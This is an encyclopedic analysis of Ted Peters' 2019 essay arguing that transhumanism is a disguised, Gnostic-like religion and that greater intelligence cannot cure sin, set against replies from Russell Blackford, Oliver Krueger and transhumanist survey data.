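# Ted Peters' "The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian"

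## The essay, its author and what it claims

*The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian* (2019) is an essay by the American Lutheran theologian Ted Peters about transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, weak bodies and limited intelligence. It appeared in volume 7, number 2 (pages 97 to 117) of *Scientia et Fides*, a journal of science and religion from Nicolaus Copernicus University in Poland. Peters argues that transhumanism, which he usually shortens to H+ (for "Humanity Plus"), is a religion in disguise. He says its followers expect greater intelligence to do for human beings what Christians expect God to do. He replies that the human fault is sin, which lies in the will, and that greater intelligence cannot cure it.

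Peters presents the essay as public theology, which addresses the whole society and aims at the common good. Such theology, he says, begins in the church, faces criticism in the academy and then goes out into the wider culture for that culture's benefit. His purpose here is apologetic, meaning that he wants to make a reasoned case for Christian belief to people who may not share it. The essay should therefore be judged partly on whether it gives those readers some reason to think in terms of sin and grace, which a sermon could take for granted.

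### Ted Peters

Peters (b. 1941) taught systematic theology in Berkeley, California, and is now emeritus professor at the Graduate Theological Union and Pacific Lutheran Theological Seminary there. He also co-edits the journal *Theology and Science*. *Ted Peters*, a profile from ISCAST, an Australian organisation for science and Christianity, lists 53 years as an ordained Lutheran pastor. He retired from full-time teaching in spring 2012 after more than three decades, and that August his colleagues dedicated an issue of Currents in Theology and Mission to him, titled *Back to God's Future* (2012).

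Peters has spent much of his career on biotechnology. According to Day1's *The Rev. Dr. Ted Peters*, a biography from an American religious broadcaster, he led a project funded by the US National Institutes of Health from 1990 to 1994 on the theological and ethical questions of human genome research. From 1998 to 2002 he sat on the ethics board of the Geron Corporation, a stem cell company, and he later co-wrote a book urging Christians to support stem cell research.

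Peters also encountered the promise of endless life early on, through Geron. In *The Future of Transhumanism as a New Religious Movement*, an undated talk to a transhumanist audience, he recalls that the company's founder, Michael West, hoped to beat death with stem cells. Most of Geron's scientists came to think that nobody would live past about 120 whatever they did, and that they should aim to keep the organs healthy until then. "I've seen this one before," Peters told his listeners. So some of his caution about transhumanist forecasts comes from watching scientists scale back their goals rather than from doctrine.

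### The route from brain chips to grace

The essay has eight numbered parts, and the early ones introduce the technical vocabulary. Peters starts with phones and smart watches, which he says have become so intimate that they already extend the self. A further step would be intelligence amplification (IA), which means using technology to raise a person's own intelligence. His example is a chip in the brain that gives the mind immediate access to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or, better, to Wikipedia with daily updates by satellite. He doubts his own example, since having more information to hand may not make someone more intelligent. Artificial intelligence, by contrast, belongs to a machine, such as a robot that vacuums a carpet. In 2019, before ChatGPT was released, Peters denied that any computer was yet intelligent.

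Transhumanists expect this kind of enhancement to lead to the posthuman, a biological or digital being that will succeed present humans. Peters borrows a description from the transhumanist writer Natasha Vita-More. She imagines a person who can exist in a biological body or some other medium, lives much longer than people do now and probably travels beyond Earth's orbit. Peters admits that nobody has settled exactly what "posthuman" means.

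Peters quotes two definitions of transhumanism that don't quite match. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an interdisciplinary way of evaluating future technologies, including those that threaten the survival of civilisation. Max More, another philosopher of the movement, describes a family of philosophies of life that seek to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form. Peters argues against something much closer to More's version. A person could do everything in Bostrom's definition without wanting posthumans to exist. The rest of the essay relies on the claim that enhanced intelligence is the key to overcoming human limits, which is Peters' own interpretation of Bostrom.

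Part two moves to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above the human level, in a machine or an enhanced human. The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecasts a "Singularity" in about 2045, after which superintelligence directs its own further growth. In his forecast, people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine builds a still more intelligent one, and the process soon runs beyond human control. Human minds might also reach superintelligence through mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's working into a computer, where the person is supposed to continue. Kurzweil thinks a sufficiently detailed scan would capture someone's whole personality, memory, skills and history. This assumes that intelligence is a pattern of information that either a brain or a computer could carry.

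At the end of this part, Peters compares his ranking of values with the transhumanist one. He ranks love above intelligence because greater intelligence could make evil more destructive, while greater love brings compassion and peace at any level of intelligence.

In the title of his third part, Peters asks whether evolution is really progressive. Kurzweil and Simon Young, who wrote a transhumanist manifesto, both treat technology as the continuation of biological evolution and call the outcome inevitable. Kurzweil even says the universe's purpose is to move toward greater intelligence and knowledge. Peters draws attention to this confident language and plainly distrusts it, but he doesn't use biology to argue against it, so he exposes the assumption that evolution is progressive without refuting it.

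The environment comes fourth. Kurzweil expects nanotechnology, the building of devices at the scale of molecules, to clean up industry, and other new technologies to help end hunger and poverty. Peters grants that this is a "noble vision", but then turns to Reinhold Niebuhr, the American Protestant theologian who lost his faith in technological progress between the two world wars. Niebuhr taught that history reaches its fulfilment only beyond history, so people who plan to complete it by human effort think too highly of themselves. Peters still wants Christians to hold up a utopian future as a goal and a spur to moral change, while staying modest about what sinful people can do without God's help.

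In part five, on death, Peters distinguishes two ways of escaping it. The first, radical life extension, would lengthen biological life far beyond its present span by repairing or preventing ageing. Its best-known advocate, Aubrey de Grey, forecasts that the average person will soon be able to expect to live at least 1,000 years, with accidents, suicide and homicide as the remaining causes of death. De Grey himself hesitates to accept the transhumanist label, since he aims to improve human life as it exists now. The second way, which Peters calls cybernetic immortality, is living forever as an uploaded mind.

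In part six, Peters enjoys the irony that theologians now defend the body, which an uploaded mind would leave behind. He cites Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a scholar of Judaism, who rejects transhumanism because she thinks it plans the obsolescence of the human species. He also loosely paraphrases a Vatican document, *Communion and Stewardship*. In the document, "radically immoral" describes changing a person's genetic identity by producing a less than human being, but Peters applies the phrase to any change in the genetic identity that people inherit. He leaves open whether the same verdict would cover scientists who altered the genome to create a posthuman.

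Some believers have still embraced transhumanism, and part seven introduces two who combine it with their own traditions: Michael LaTorra, a Buddhist, and Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon. Peters answers that transhumanism no more needs added religion than sea water needs added salt. The earlier parts lead up to his argument in part eight, where he likens transhumanism to Gnosticism, a label for ancient religious movements that taught salvation of the spirit through knowledge. He objects that people who know what is right can still choose evil. He contrasts salvation through knowledge with the Christian teaching of sin and grace, which holds that the human will has turned from God and neighbour and that only God's gift can restore it.

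### A critic with sympathies

Peters sounds alarmed in places. He compares trust in technological progress to boarding "a hot air balloon in a hurricane", and near the start he asks whether transhumanists are the wolves in sheep's clothing that Jesus warned about. He answers "No and yes". His friendly example is Hank Pellissier, who directs a charity that supports schooling and medical care for poor children in Africa, Peru and Bangladesh. His other example is Zoltan Istvan, the founder of a US Transhumanist Party, who wants God kept out of public life. In the conclusion, Peters says the transhumanist vision of a healed future deserves applause.

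Peters went further in *Ted Peters*, an undated profile page on the website I Am Transhuman, where he called himself "a transhumanist sympathizer" who takes up the movement's ideas "with a critical eye". He praised transhumanists for imagining a better future and working towards it, but cautioned that human sin might turn technology to destruction long before any utopia arrived.

Some theologians have thought Peters too friendly to transhumanism. In *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?* (2022), he reports that Celia Deane-Drummond, a fellow theologian, said she was warier than he was of the slide from enhancement to transhumanism. He replied that the Christian should board the transhumanist train and later get off. Peters (2024), writing again in *Scientia et Fides*, pictured a theologian at a supermarket shelf who feels the avocados, buys some of what transhumanism has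 to sell and leaves the rest, using the Christian mission as the test. His position has changed little since 2019. He welcomes many of transhumanism's tools and much of its hope, but does not accept either as a substitute for God.

### What "unrealistic" means

Peters calls transhumanism unrealistic from the abstract to the conclusion, but he moves between two senses of the word without warning. In everyday speech, an unrealistic forecast is one that won't come true. Peters also draws on Niebuhr's Christian realism, which holds that sin limits what people can achieve on their own, so a view that ignores this limit is unrealistic. A reader could come away believing that Peters had shown mind uploading to be impossible, when his main point is that uploaded people would still be sinners.

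There are really three claims here:

- the technology would not make people good;
- it cannot save them;
- it may never arrive.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. If the brain chip works and people who have it live for a thousand years, the forecast was sound, but those people might use their long lives and quick minds to exploit everyone else. If somebody invents a drug that reliably makes its users kinder, that would count heavily against the claim that technology cannot make people good. Peters could still say that such people need forgiveness and resurrection, and that no drug supplies either.

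The essay's argument depends mostly on its moral claim, which deserves attention first because, if true, it is true however well the machines perform. Peters argues that advanced intelligence would, if anything, give people more opportunity for "perversion, exploitation, and violence", a conclusion an atheist could also accept. The claim can be tested partly by argument about whether wrongdoing comes from the will rather than from ignorance, and partly by evidence about whether people who know more or reason better behave better.

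The claim that technology cannot save is much harder for an atheist to accept, or even to dispute. Peters uses "salvation" to mean reconciliation with God, forgiveness of sins and resurrection from the dead. In *H+ 2* (2022), a post on the religion website Patheos, he separates the future that people make out of what the past has given them (*futurum*) from the future that only God can create (*adventus*). Technological progress belongs to *futurum* and salvation to *adventus*. On those definitions no invention could save anyone, so technical success or failure doesn't affect the claim. Readers can still examine the theology behind the definitions and whether transhumanists promise salvation in the first place. Someone who only wants a longer and healthier life has made no such promise. Checking whether transhumanists do promise salvation requires comparing their writings with what religions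 teach, and the same comparison is needed to judge the charge that transhumanism is a disguised religion.

The remaining claims are forecasts, which can be checked against the record of artificial intelligence, ageing research and brain emulation since 2019. Peters' position on them is less firm than his tone suggests. He says that transhumanism "promises more than it can deliver", but he nearly takes this back on ageing. He notes that demographers used to expect gains in longevity to level off, yet life expectancy has kept rising in much of the developed world. He asks whether the transhumanists might be the realists, then quotes the ageing researcher Thomas Kirkwood, who asks whether research can hope to achieve anything useful against ageing and answers "emphatically yes". Peters concedes less here than he seems to, because Kirkwood is talking about intervening in the causes of ageing,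 which is far short of de Grey's thousand-year lifespans.

By 2026 Peters had further softened the charge about forecasting. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer*, an exchange with Mercer, a scholar of religion open to a posthuman species, he calls it "realistic to speculate" about what transhumanism and posthumanism would mean. He also agrees with Mercer that technological progress cannot save human beings from their sinful condition.

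## The argument that intelligence cannot cure sin

Peters spreads his central argument across the whole essay and never numbers its steps. In order, they are:

1. Transhumanists trace human trouble to limited intelligence, so they expect greater intelligence to end it.
2. The trouble really comes from the will. People who have all the knowledge they need can still choose evil.
3. More knowledge or intelligence does not reform the will.
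4. Superintelligence would therefore enlarge the means of doing harm and leave the wish to do it untouched.
5. Only God's grace can heal the will.

The claim about harm follows from the two before it if intelligence brings power, which few people dispute. The claim about grace doesn't follow from the rest, because someone could agree that clever people do wicked things and that cleverer people might do worse, but still think that something other than grace heals the will, or that nothing does.

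To explain how AI could cause harm, Peters quotes the Roman Catholic theologian Brian Patrick Green, who expects AI to serve evil ends "at the bidding of its human masters". Peters conflates this use of AI as a tool with Kurzweil's Singularity, in which machines no longer follow human orders. Any harm those machines did would depend on their own goals, regardless of the state of anyone's will.

### Niebuhr on limits and pride

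Peters takes much of his account of sin from Niebuhr's *The Nature and Destiny of Man* (1941). Niebuhr distinguished being finite from being sinful. He thought people aren't at fault for knowing little and dying soon, but that they sin when they refuse to accept these limits. He wrote of history's "proud and premature efforts to escape finiteness".

Niebuhr's account implies a harsher charge against transhumanism than a warning about misuse. Transhumanists aim to overcome limits, so by his reasoning their project might be sinful even if nobody ever turned it into a weapon. Peters quotes the passage but doesn't press the charge that far, because he wants much of the research to go ahead.

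Niebuhr was also more modest about Christian hope than Peters is. In the lines Peters quotes, Niebuhr called this hope "less absurd" than doctrines in which human beings complete history by their own powers. Peters turns this into the claim that sin and grace give a "much more realistic" picture of humanity. An atheist could find both hopes absurd and still agree with Niebuhr's comparison.

### Love above intelligence

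Peters ranks love above intelligence in one short paragraph of the essay. He discussed the idea at greater length that same year in *Artificial Intelligence versus Agape Love* (*agape* is the New Testament's Greek word for self-giving love). The fullest version is his 2022 article on superintelligence and spiritual enhancement, reprinted in Trothen and Mercer's *Ethics, Religion, and Spiritual Health* (2022). By spiritual enhancement he means growth in qualities such as compassion, moral resolve and faith. He argues that superintelligence would "not automatically" bring this growth, because intelligence has no built-in moral compass and, like a seesaw, can tip towards good or evil.

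Peters supports this with a definition from two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who collected dozens of attempts to define intelligence and summarized them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition leaves open which goals, so a skilled poisoner can be as intelligent as a skilled nurse. Something besides intelligence has to determine the goals, and one doesn't have to be a Christian to see this.

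Peters thinks love supplies what intelligence lacks, and he draws on the Danish philosopher Knud Løgstrup to explain why. Løgstrup held that people are bound up with one another before they are separate individuals, and that every relationship carries an unspoken demand to look after the other person. Peters thinks this demand was part of human life before God gave Moses any commandment. This gives readers outside the church a reason to consider his argument, which the essay's quotations from Paul don't.

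The comparison favours love, though, because Peters sets bare intelligence beside love at its best. A father who loves his sick daughter may still give her a quack remedy, and people who love their own nation have started wars. Peters would reply that *agape* extends to every neighbour, which addresses the wars but not the quack remedy. A better answer could draw on the 2022 article, where Peters lists seven marks of intelligence, starting with the boundary between inside and outside that even a microbe has and ending with sound judgment, which love needs if it is to do any good.

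### Progress and God's future

Peters uses evolution to explain transhumanists' confidence. If the universe is heading for greater intelligence anyway, nobody needs to worry much about what people will do with it. Peters (2024), in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity*, shows how Simon Young moves from biology to ethics. Young thinks that evolution builds ever more complex structures and that human beings have an innate "will to evolve", and he concludes that they ought to foster it. This conclusion doesn't follow, because evolution has also produced things that nobody feels obliged to foster, such as tapeworms.

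In earlier work Peters attacked the same confidence with his distinction between *futurum*, which people make, and *adventus*, which only God can bring. The essay uses neither word and draws instead on Niebuhr's teaching about fulfilment beyond history. Peters returned to the distinction in a 2022 Patheos post, where he said that *adventus* is at work now as well as at the end of time. In his view, God frees each moment from the grip of past causes, and this is what allows human beings to create anything new. Human progress therefore already depends on God, so Peters doesn't see technology as God's competitor.

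In the same post he says that *futurum* is "commonly known as progress". That wording is a problem because a future that grows out of the present may well be worse than the present.

### Russell Blackford's reply

Russell Blackford, an Australian philosopher and self-described outspoken atheist, had complained about exactly this in reply to an earlier Peters article, "Transhumanism and the Posthuman Future". Peters published it in June 2008, eleven years before the essay, in an issue of the online magazine *The Global Spiral* that was largely critical of transhumanism.

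Blackford responded twice. In his first response, published in July 2008 on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he called Peters' article the best of the six he was discussing. Peters had argued that transhumanists were naive about progress because they ignored the human habit of turning good into evil, but also that research should go ahead under constant watch. Blackford thought this perfectly sensible, but pointed out that a transhumanist could say it too, so it can't be a criticism of transhumanism. He suggested that Peters become a friendly critic of the movement. Peters came close to that when he called himself a sympathiser and wished for "a realistic transhumanist zeal".

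Blackford's longer reply, Metanexus' *H+: Trite Truths About Technology*, starts from what he considers the essential idea of transhumanism, that it is desirable, within limits still to be investigated, to use technology to enhance human capacities. People who accept this disagree about nearly everything else. Some only want quick approval for a few controversial therapies, while others imagine re-engineering galaxies. Blackford says that Peters combined the views of Kurzweil and Young and treated the result as the movement's creed, although Young's book represents little more than Young's own views.

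Blackford then disputes the argument from *futurum*. As he reconstructs it, Peters reasoned that transhumanists believe in *futurum*, that this belief depends on a doctrine of progress, that such a doctrine is naive, and so that transhumanists are naive. Blackford accepts that most transhumanists expect the future to come out of the present by natural causes, but he denies that this commits them to any doctrine of progress. Someone can expect the future to be very different, because the last few centuries have been, and still fear that it will be dreadful. *Adventus*, he adds, is a very old idea, and nobody has ever observed the divine acts it involves. Peters would answer by citing Easter, which he regards as an advance instance of God's new creation, so the two men disagree about what has happened in history.

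Blackford supplies the evolutionary biology that Peters left out. Organisms that reproduce more efficiently in a given environment pass on more of their genes, and this process has no built-in direction and contains no values. He accepts that transhumanists who think otherwise can be criticized, but says in a note that he can't see that Young made this mistake. The passages Peters quoted in 2024 suggest that Young did make it, since he wanted people to act in harmony with "the essential nature of the evolutionary process".

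The "trite truths" of the title are six things that Blackford thinks nobody would deny. New technologies involve trade-offs. People find unexpected uses for them. Implants are imperfect and wear out. Predictions about technology are unreliable. Some people will use new technologies out of spite, and most will use them out of self-interest. Science fiction is one resource for thinking about all this. He says that if transhumanist manifestos leave these points out, it is most likely because they are too obvious to mention.

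Blackford also thinks Peters is too gloomy about people. Peters had used computer viruses, which he said exist only to destroy, as evidence of something wrong in the human mind. Blackford replies that most computer users don't write viruses and regard those who do as pests. He adds that people have strong tendencies to sympathise and cooperate, and that a society made up mainly of malicious people couldn't hold together. He distinguishes malice from self-interest, which he doesn't consider sinful so long as people pursue it within fair rules.

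Blackford's last main complaint is about religion. Peters had told transhumanists not to expect obstruction from Christians, but Blackford thought they were right to expect it, given the religious opposition to anaesthesia and the contraceptive pill.

### What the 2019 essay answers

Peters doesn't mention Blackford in the essay, and on some points his position hasn't changed. He still bases his account of transhumanism mostly on Kurzweil, with support from Young, though he now includes Bostrom, More, Vita-More and de Grey. He still writes that Kurzweil is "like most in the H+ movement" in treating technology as a continuation of evolution, but he offers no evidence about most of the movement.

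Peters' claim that transhumanists have faith in progress has some support from within the movement. James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, describes his colleagues as torn between an Enlightenment faith in inevitable progress and a rational awareness that humanity may not have a future. But Blackford is right that transhumanists can do without this faith. IEET's *Rational Capitulationism* rejects any absolute technological progress and sees no contradiction in still wanting posthumans.

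The essay actually helps Blackford's case about religious obstruction. In the passage Peters quotes from *Communion and Stewardship*, the Vatican also calls it "unthinkable" to use genetic modification to produce a superhuman.

Peters does better on the trite truths. It is trite to say that people misuse technology, but not that more intelligent people would go on misusing it, because a transhumanist could admit every abuse in the historical record and blame it on stupidity. The essay thereby improves on the 2008 thesis as Blackford quotes it. Peters earlier said that transhumanists forget about evil, and he now argues that increasing intelligence, as they propose, won't reduce it.

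Blackford's point that most people are decent doesn't refute the doctrine of sin, because Peters uses "sin" to mean estrangement from God and neighbour, and a kind person can be estranged from God. By the same reasoning, computer viruses were never good evidence for the doctrine. In a note to his 2022 article, Peters says he doesn't mean that transhumanists themselves are immoral. He also quotes the Methodist theologian Alan Weissenbacher, who says that what people make tends to reflect their sins even when they have the best intentions.

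Another, secular answer is that the decency of most people offers less protection as tools become more powerful, because a few malicious people can do more damage. This makes the claim that technology enlarges the means of harm more worrying, but it is an argument for better security and doesn't require everyone else to have a corrupted will.

### Whether transhumanists overlook evil

The weakest of the five steps concerns what transhumanists believe. Even the definition Peters takes from Bostrom allows for threats to civilisation, and Blackford had pointed to Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risks, which are dangers that could wipe out humanity or ruin its future. Bostrom, like Peters, also appeals to realism, asking in *The Future of Humanity* for "realistic pictures of what the future might bring" so that people can make sound decisions.

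Hughes (2007) reproduces Bostrom's list of transhumanist values. Bostrom lists global security and technological progress as basic conditions, and also includes peace, international cooperation and stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Someone who expected intelligence to cure malice wouldn't need to list those. But Bostrom also rejects the idea of hubris, so Niebuhr's complaint about pride still applies to the list.

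Bostrom even shares a version of the claim that intelligence doesn't reform the will. He holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligent machine might brilliantly pursue something worthless or terrible. Peters noticed part of this in 2024, in a paper where Bostrom discusses trying to "give the AI a goal". He wrote that Bostrom "inadvertently admits" that a machine can't produce its own ultimate value. But the admission is deliberate, since the independence of goals from intelligence is one of Bostrom's main reasons for thinking superintelligence is dangerous.

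Transhumanists do differ here, and it is fair to criticize Kurzweil's talk of a universe whose purpose is greater intelligence. Frodeman (2020), in *Blank and Pitiless*, makes a similar complaint without Peters' theology. He says transhumanists concentrate on cognition and technology when they could be trying to make people more honest, empathetic or kind.

In *Technological Salvation?*, a 2026 post on his Substack, Peters sorts opinion about technology into three positions. The thesis is that technology will bring utopia and everlasting life. In the antithesis, religious believers see idolatry and call for repentance. The synthesis is that technology is God's gift for people to use well. His example of the thesis is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei describes a world in which powerful AI has helped to defeat most diseases and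 lift billions of people out of poverty, perhaps within five to ten years. Peters finds the dangers described in Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), close to terrifying. He says Amodei supplies first the thesis and then "the warnings that belong to the antithesis".

The warnings don't quite belong there, because in Peters' own summary Amodei thinks people can manage the risks and doesn't ask anyone to repent. He and Peters agree that people may do terrible things with powerful AI, but they disagree about whether human beings can prevent it by their own efforts. Peters would have had a better argument in 2019 if he had begun with that disagreement.

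### Whether anything else reforms the will

As evidence about the will, Peters points out that people who know better still do wrong. Socrates denied this, arguing that a person who chooses evil hasn't really understood what is good. Most people's experience supports Peters, since plenty of people smoke even though they understand what smoking does. But this shows only that ignorance isn't the sole cause of wrongdoing, and it could still be a major one.

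Moira McQueen, a Catholic bioethicist, gives an example in the same Trothen and Mercer collection. Canadians learned facts about the treatment of Indigenous peoples that others may have deliberately concealed. The country then acknowledged the wrong and began to change its behaviour. Knowledge was not enough by itself, but it started the change. McQueen concludes that a change in what people know and value has to come first. She doubts the evidence for moral enhancement is strong yet, but she thinks safe, voluntary improvements in cognition would deserve a place if they led to better moral thinking.

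Other proposals don't rely on knowledge. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue for moral bioenhancement, which would use biomedical means to improve people's moral motives. If it worked, it would act on the motives that Peters says intelligence leaves alone. Peters doesn't discuss it in the essay, but he does in the 2022 article, where he quotes Persson and Savulescu alongside two critics, Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine, who think that the available brain interventions have no moral benefit or make matters worse. He declines to wait for that debate to end. He accepts that drugs can influence moral dispositions, but he doubts that they can replace free will, judgment and resolve.

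He relies on several allies for this:

- Lisa Fullam, a virtue ethicist, argues that nobody can engineer virtue into a person's genes, because people acquire it only through self-discipline.
- Gayle Woloschak, an Orthodox biologist, says that scientists have little ability to find genes for virtuous behaviour, and that holiness in any case depends on both the person's choice and God's action.
- Ronald Cole-Turner, a Reformed theologian, thinks that enhancement feeds the desire to expand the self, whereas Christian love gives the self away.

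These objections count against a pill that makes people good without any effort, but much less against one that makes the effort easier, for example by calming a violent temper long enough for the person to practise patience. Peters also reports, without objection, a proposal that would use technology to help form the will. Green suggests that AI and virtual reality could train people in virtue by taking them through far more moral situations than they would ever meet in life.

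### Why only grace?

Fullam's argument creates a difficulty for Peters too. If self-discipline produces virtue, then grace isn't the only thing that changes people. Peters ends the 2022 article by saying that intelligence needs the addition of a "willful decision to act morally", and in 2024 he wrote that a better world depends on good decisions made by free will. Yet in this essay he says that only divine grace can transform the will. Lutherans have long reconciled such statements by saying that people can live a decent outward life by their own efforts but can't put themselves right with God. Peters doesn't draw that distinction in the essay. If he did, "only grace" would be a claim about standing before God, and it would leave open whether parents, courts and perhaps pharmacologists can make people treat each other better.

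He comes closer to it in the 2024 article, where he says that humanity is "*semper* [always] sinful" and that radical life extension or an uploaded existence would only prolong the fallen state. But if people are always sinful, grace doesn't stop them doing wrong in this life either. For Peters, healing comes through forgiveness and is complete only at the resurrection. He is comparing what technology can do within history with what God will do at the end of it, and he offers no evidence that grace improves conduct in the meantime more than the alternatives do. McQueen remarks that Canada's Christians had the commandment to love their neighbours all along, and that many had ignored it.

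## The comparison of transhumanism with religion and Gnosticism

Peters accuses transhumanists of offering a false salvation, which assumes that they offer salvation at all. Most of them would deny this, so he argues that they have a religion without recognising it. In the seventh part of the essay, he sets out the beliefs that he thinks make transhumanism "already religious". In his account, transhumanists believe that evolution has a purpose, that technological progress leads to greater good, that enhanced intelligence will save them, and that a utopia of immortal posthumans lies ahead.

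Peters draws on Paul Tillich, a German-American theologian who understood religion as ultimate concern, meaning whatever a person takes so seriously that everything else comes second. Tillich said, "Culture is the form of religion, and religion is the substance of culture." Peters reasons that transhumanism can be a religion without clergy or buildings because it belongs to modern technological culture and its followers make ultimate claims.

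Tillich's formula is too broad, because if religion is the substance of every culture, then the Olympic movement and the campaign for women's suffrage are as religious as transhumanism. Requiring ultimate claims narrows the category but still admits communism and nationalism, which Tillich called quasi-religions. Peters' own list is stricter. Marxists have believed that history has a direction and that revolution would bring a classless society, but they never promised anyone immortality. By that list, transhumanism resembles the traditional religions more closely than Marxism does, and Peters' argument would have been stronger if he had stopped there.

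The list still fits Kurzweil better than it fits the transhumanist movement. Blackford made the same complaint about Peters' earlier portrait. A transhumanist who wants drugs against ageing and sees no purpose in evolution doesn't match most of the list.

Whether transhumanism counts as a religion also depends on what the definition of religion leaves out. In *Religious Dimensions in Transhumanist and Posthumanist Philosophies of Science*, Juozelis (2021) sets aside belief in supernatural powers as a trivial notion of religion. By that notion, most transhumanists have no religion. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, whom Peters quotes against transhumanism, gave one article a compromise title, *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*.

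### What transhumanists report about themselves

The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2004 and 2005 and received more than 1,100 replies. Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue*, reports that 62% described themselves as secular and 24% as religious or spiritual, while the rest chose neither or didn't know. In the same survey, 93% said they expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than from "divine intervention, grace, or redemption". IEET's *Problems of Transhumanism* reports that 93% again said so when the association repeated the question in 2007, and that about two-thirds of those members were non-theists.

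The Terasem Movement paid for another poll in July 2012, which drew 818 people in nine days. IEET reported that 81.4% were not religious and 9.5% were Christian.

Cannon (2014), a Mormon transhumanist, cites a different IEET poll in which only about half called themselves atheist or agnostic, and says this was about 15% lower than a decade before. He may have been comparing different groups, because the 62% in the earlier survey also includes secular humanists and other non-theists. Only 46% had picked "atheist" or "agnostic". All these respondents chose to take part, so the figures describe people interested enough to answer a long questionnaire about transhumanism.

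Counting atheists among transhumanists can't refute Peters, because people with a disguised religion would give the same answers. The 93% figure is more useful to him, since it shows how few transhumanists look to grace for progress. But progress isn't salvation, and none of the reported questions asked whether greater intelligence would make people good. In the 2004–05 survey, 92% thought it would be good if people became many times more intelligent, but many people who aren't transhumanists would agree.

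Krüger (2019), in *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit*, a German study of transhumanist ideas about immortality, offers a little first-hand evidence. He recalls that nobody he spoke to at a transhumanist congress in London in 2000 had heard of Kurzweil, and he wondered whether to include Kurzweil in his book at all. Kurzweil became central only after *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, so the creed that Peters treats as the movement's own owes a lot to a latecomer. Krüger adds that religious and secular ideas of progress now mix more than they used to, which gives Peters some support.

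Fieldwork would help more than another poll. AI and Faith describes a planned book, tentatively titled *Transhumanism and Faith*, that will examine transhumanism with the methods scholars use to study new religious movements.

### The Gnostic parallel

Peters also says which religion transhumanism resembles. He takes his definition of Gnosticism from Jaroslav Pelikan, a historian of Christian doctrine, who described a system that "taught the cosmic redemption of the spirit through knowledge". Peters then matches the two item by item:

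| | Ancient Gnostics | Transhumanists |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with people | Ignorance, after a fall from the realm of light | Too little intelligence |
| What in them can be saved | A smothered divine spark | Human intelligence |
| What saves them | A redeemer who brings secret knowledge | The Singularity |
| What they gain | Redemption of the spirit | Superintelligence and even immortality |

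The top row has the best support, and Peters leaves out the strongest evidence for it. In the 1957 essay that gave transhumanism its name, the biologist Julian Huxley called human life so far a wretched makeshift rooted in ignorance, and thought people could rise above it through knowledge and understanding. In *Transhumanizm jako gnoza*, a Polish defence of the parallel that cites Peters, Płoszczyniec (2023) says the passage reads like a Gnostic's confession of faith.

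The Singularity is a much worse match for the Gnostic redeemer. In the Gnostic myths, a messenger comes from outside the world to wake people up, whereas people would build the Singularity themselves. Peters notices another difference but does not pursue it. Gnostics relied on knowledge, while transhumanists rely on intelligence, which is only the capacity for knowledge. Learning the secret was enough to save a Gnostic, but a superintelligent person would still have everything to find out.

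Krüger had argued against the parallel fourteen years before Peters' essay. In *Gnosis in Cyberspace?*, published under the spelling Krueger (2005), he answered European media theorists who saw mind uploading as a revival of Gnosticism. He first separated two groups that most people lump together. He used "transhumanists" for a movement that began in California in the 1970s and focused on practical matters such as diets, smart drugs and freezing the dead. The "posthumanists", among them Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, wanted to upload human minds and expected artificial intelligence to take over evolution.

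Krueger argued that even the second group, the posthumanists, aren't Gnostics. Ancient Gnostics thought that an evil power had made the material world and that the body was a prison, and they usually despised sex. Posthumanists are materialists who think a person is a pattern of information. They consider bodies slow and out of date, like vinyl records after compact discs appeared, but not wicked. They also want their bodies back in simulated form. The physicist Frank Tipler, whom Krueger counts as a posthumanist, assures his students that there will be sex in the virtual heaven. Krueger concludes that the posthumanists' arguments are "not Gnostic but utilitarian."

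Krueger is convincing about motives. But he tests for contempt of the world and says much less about salvation through knowledge, which is Peters' main interest. Also, not every posthumanist wants a simulated body. In a 1997 passage that Peters quotes in his 2024 article, Moravec imagines minds "totally liberated from any traces of our original body". Moravec adds that such a mind would hardly be human, and Peters roughly agrees.

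Płoszczyniec defends the parallel most carefully, but in a weaker form. He uses "Gnosticism" only for the ancient systems and "gnosis" for a way of thinking, self-salvation through knowledge, that can appear in any century. On this usage, transhumanism can be a scientific form of gnosis but not a form of Gnosticism, so Płoszczyniec would have to correct Peters' claim that it is "actually a form of Gnosticism".

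Płoszczyniec also likens Persson and Savulescu's moral bioenhancement to a passage he quotes from the *Gospel of Philip*, an ancient Gnostic text, in which whoever knows the truth is free and the free don't sin. This comparison bears directly on Peters' argument about sin. The likeness is partial, because a drug would change people's motives whether or not they had learned anything.

Peters also concedes that transhumanists have no story of a fall that salvation reverses, and no messenger, and that knowledge saves them only indirectly, by giving them tools. He grants that they sometimes praise nature and don't regard the cosmos as evil, though he thinks they are ambivalent about it at best.

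Peters' category of gnosis is also very broad. Following other scholars, he counts Auguste Comte's late philosophy as scientific gnosis and Hegel's as philosophical gnosis, and he adds a political kind in which rulers who claim to know the laws of human life try to solve its deepest problems. Readers learn little about transhumanism in particular from a label that also covers Comte, Hegel and some revolutionary governments. By 2024 Peters was using the label more sparingly. He wrote of "the gnostic fallacy", the belief that more knowledge cures human ills. Whether that belief is a fallacy doesn't depend on what Gnostics thought in the second century.

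### Keeping the body or leaving it

Peters calls both radical life extension and uploading Gnostic, but the label suits only uploading. Gnostics regard the body as a prison, and someone who believed that would be unlikely to want to live in it for another nine hundred years.

Hughes' figures from the 2004–05 survey suggest that most transhumanists are more attached to staying alive than hostile to the body. 80% thought it would be good if people could live for hundreds of years, and 78% would consider uploading if it was the only way to go on as a conscious person. The second question made uploading a last resort, so a yes doesn't show a wish to be rid of the body.

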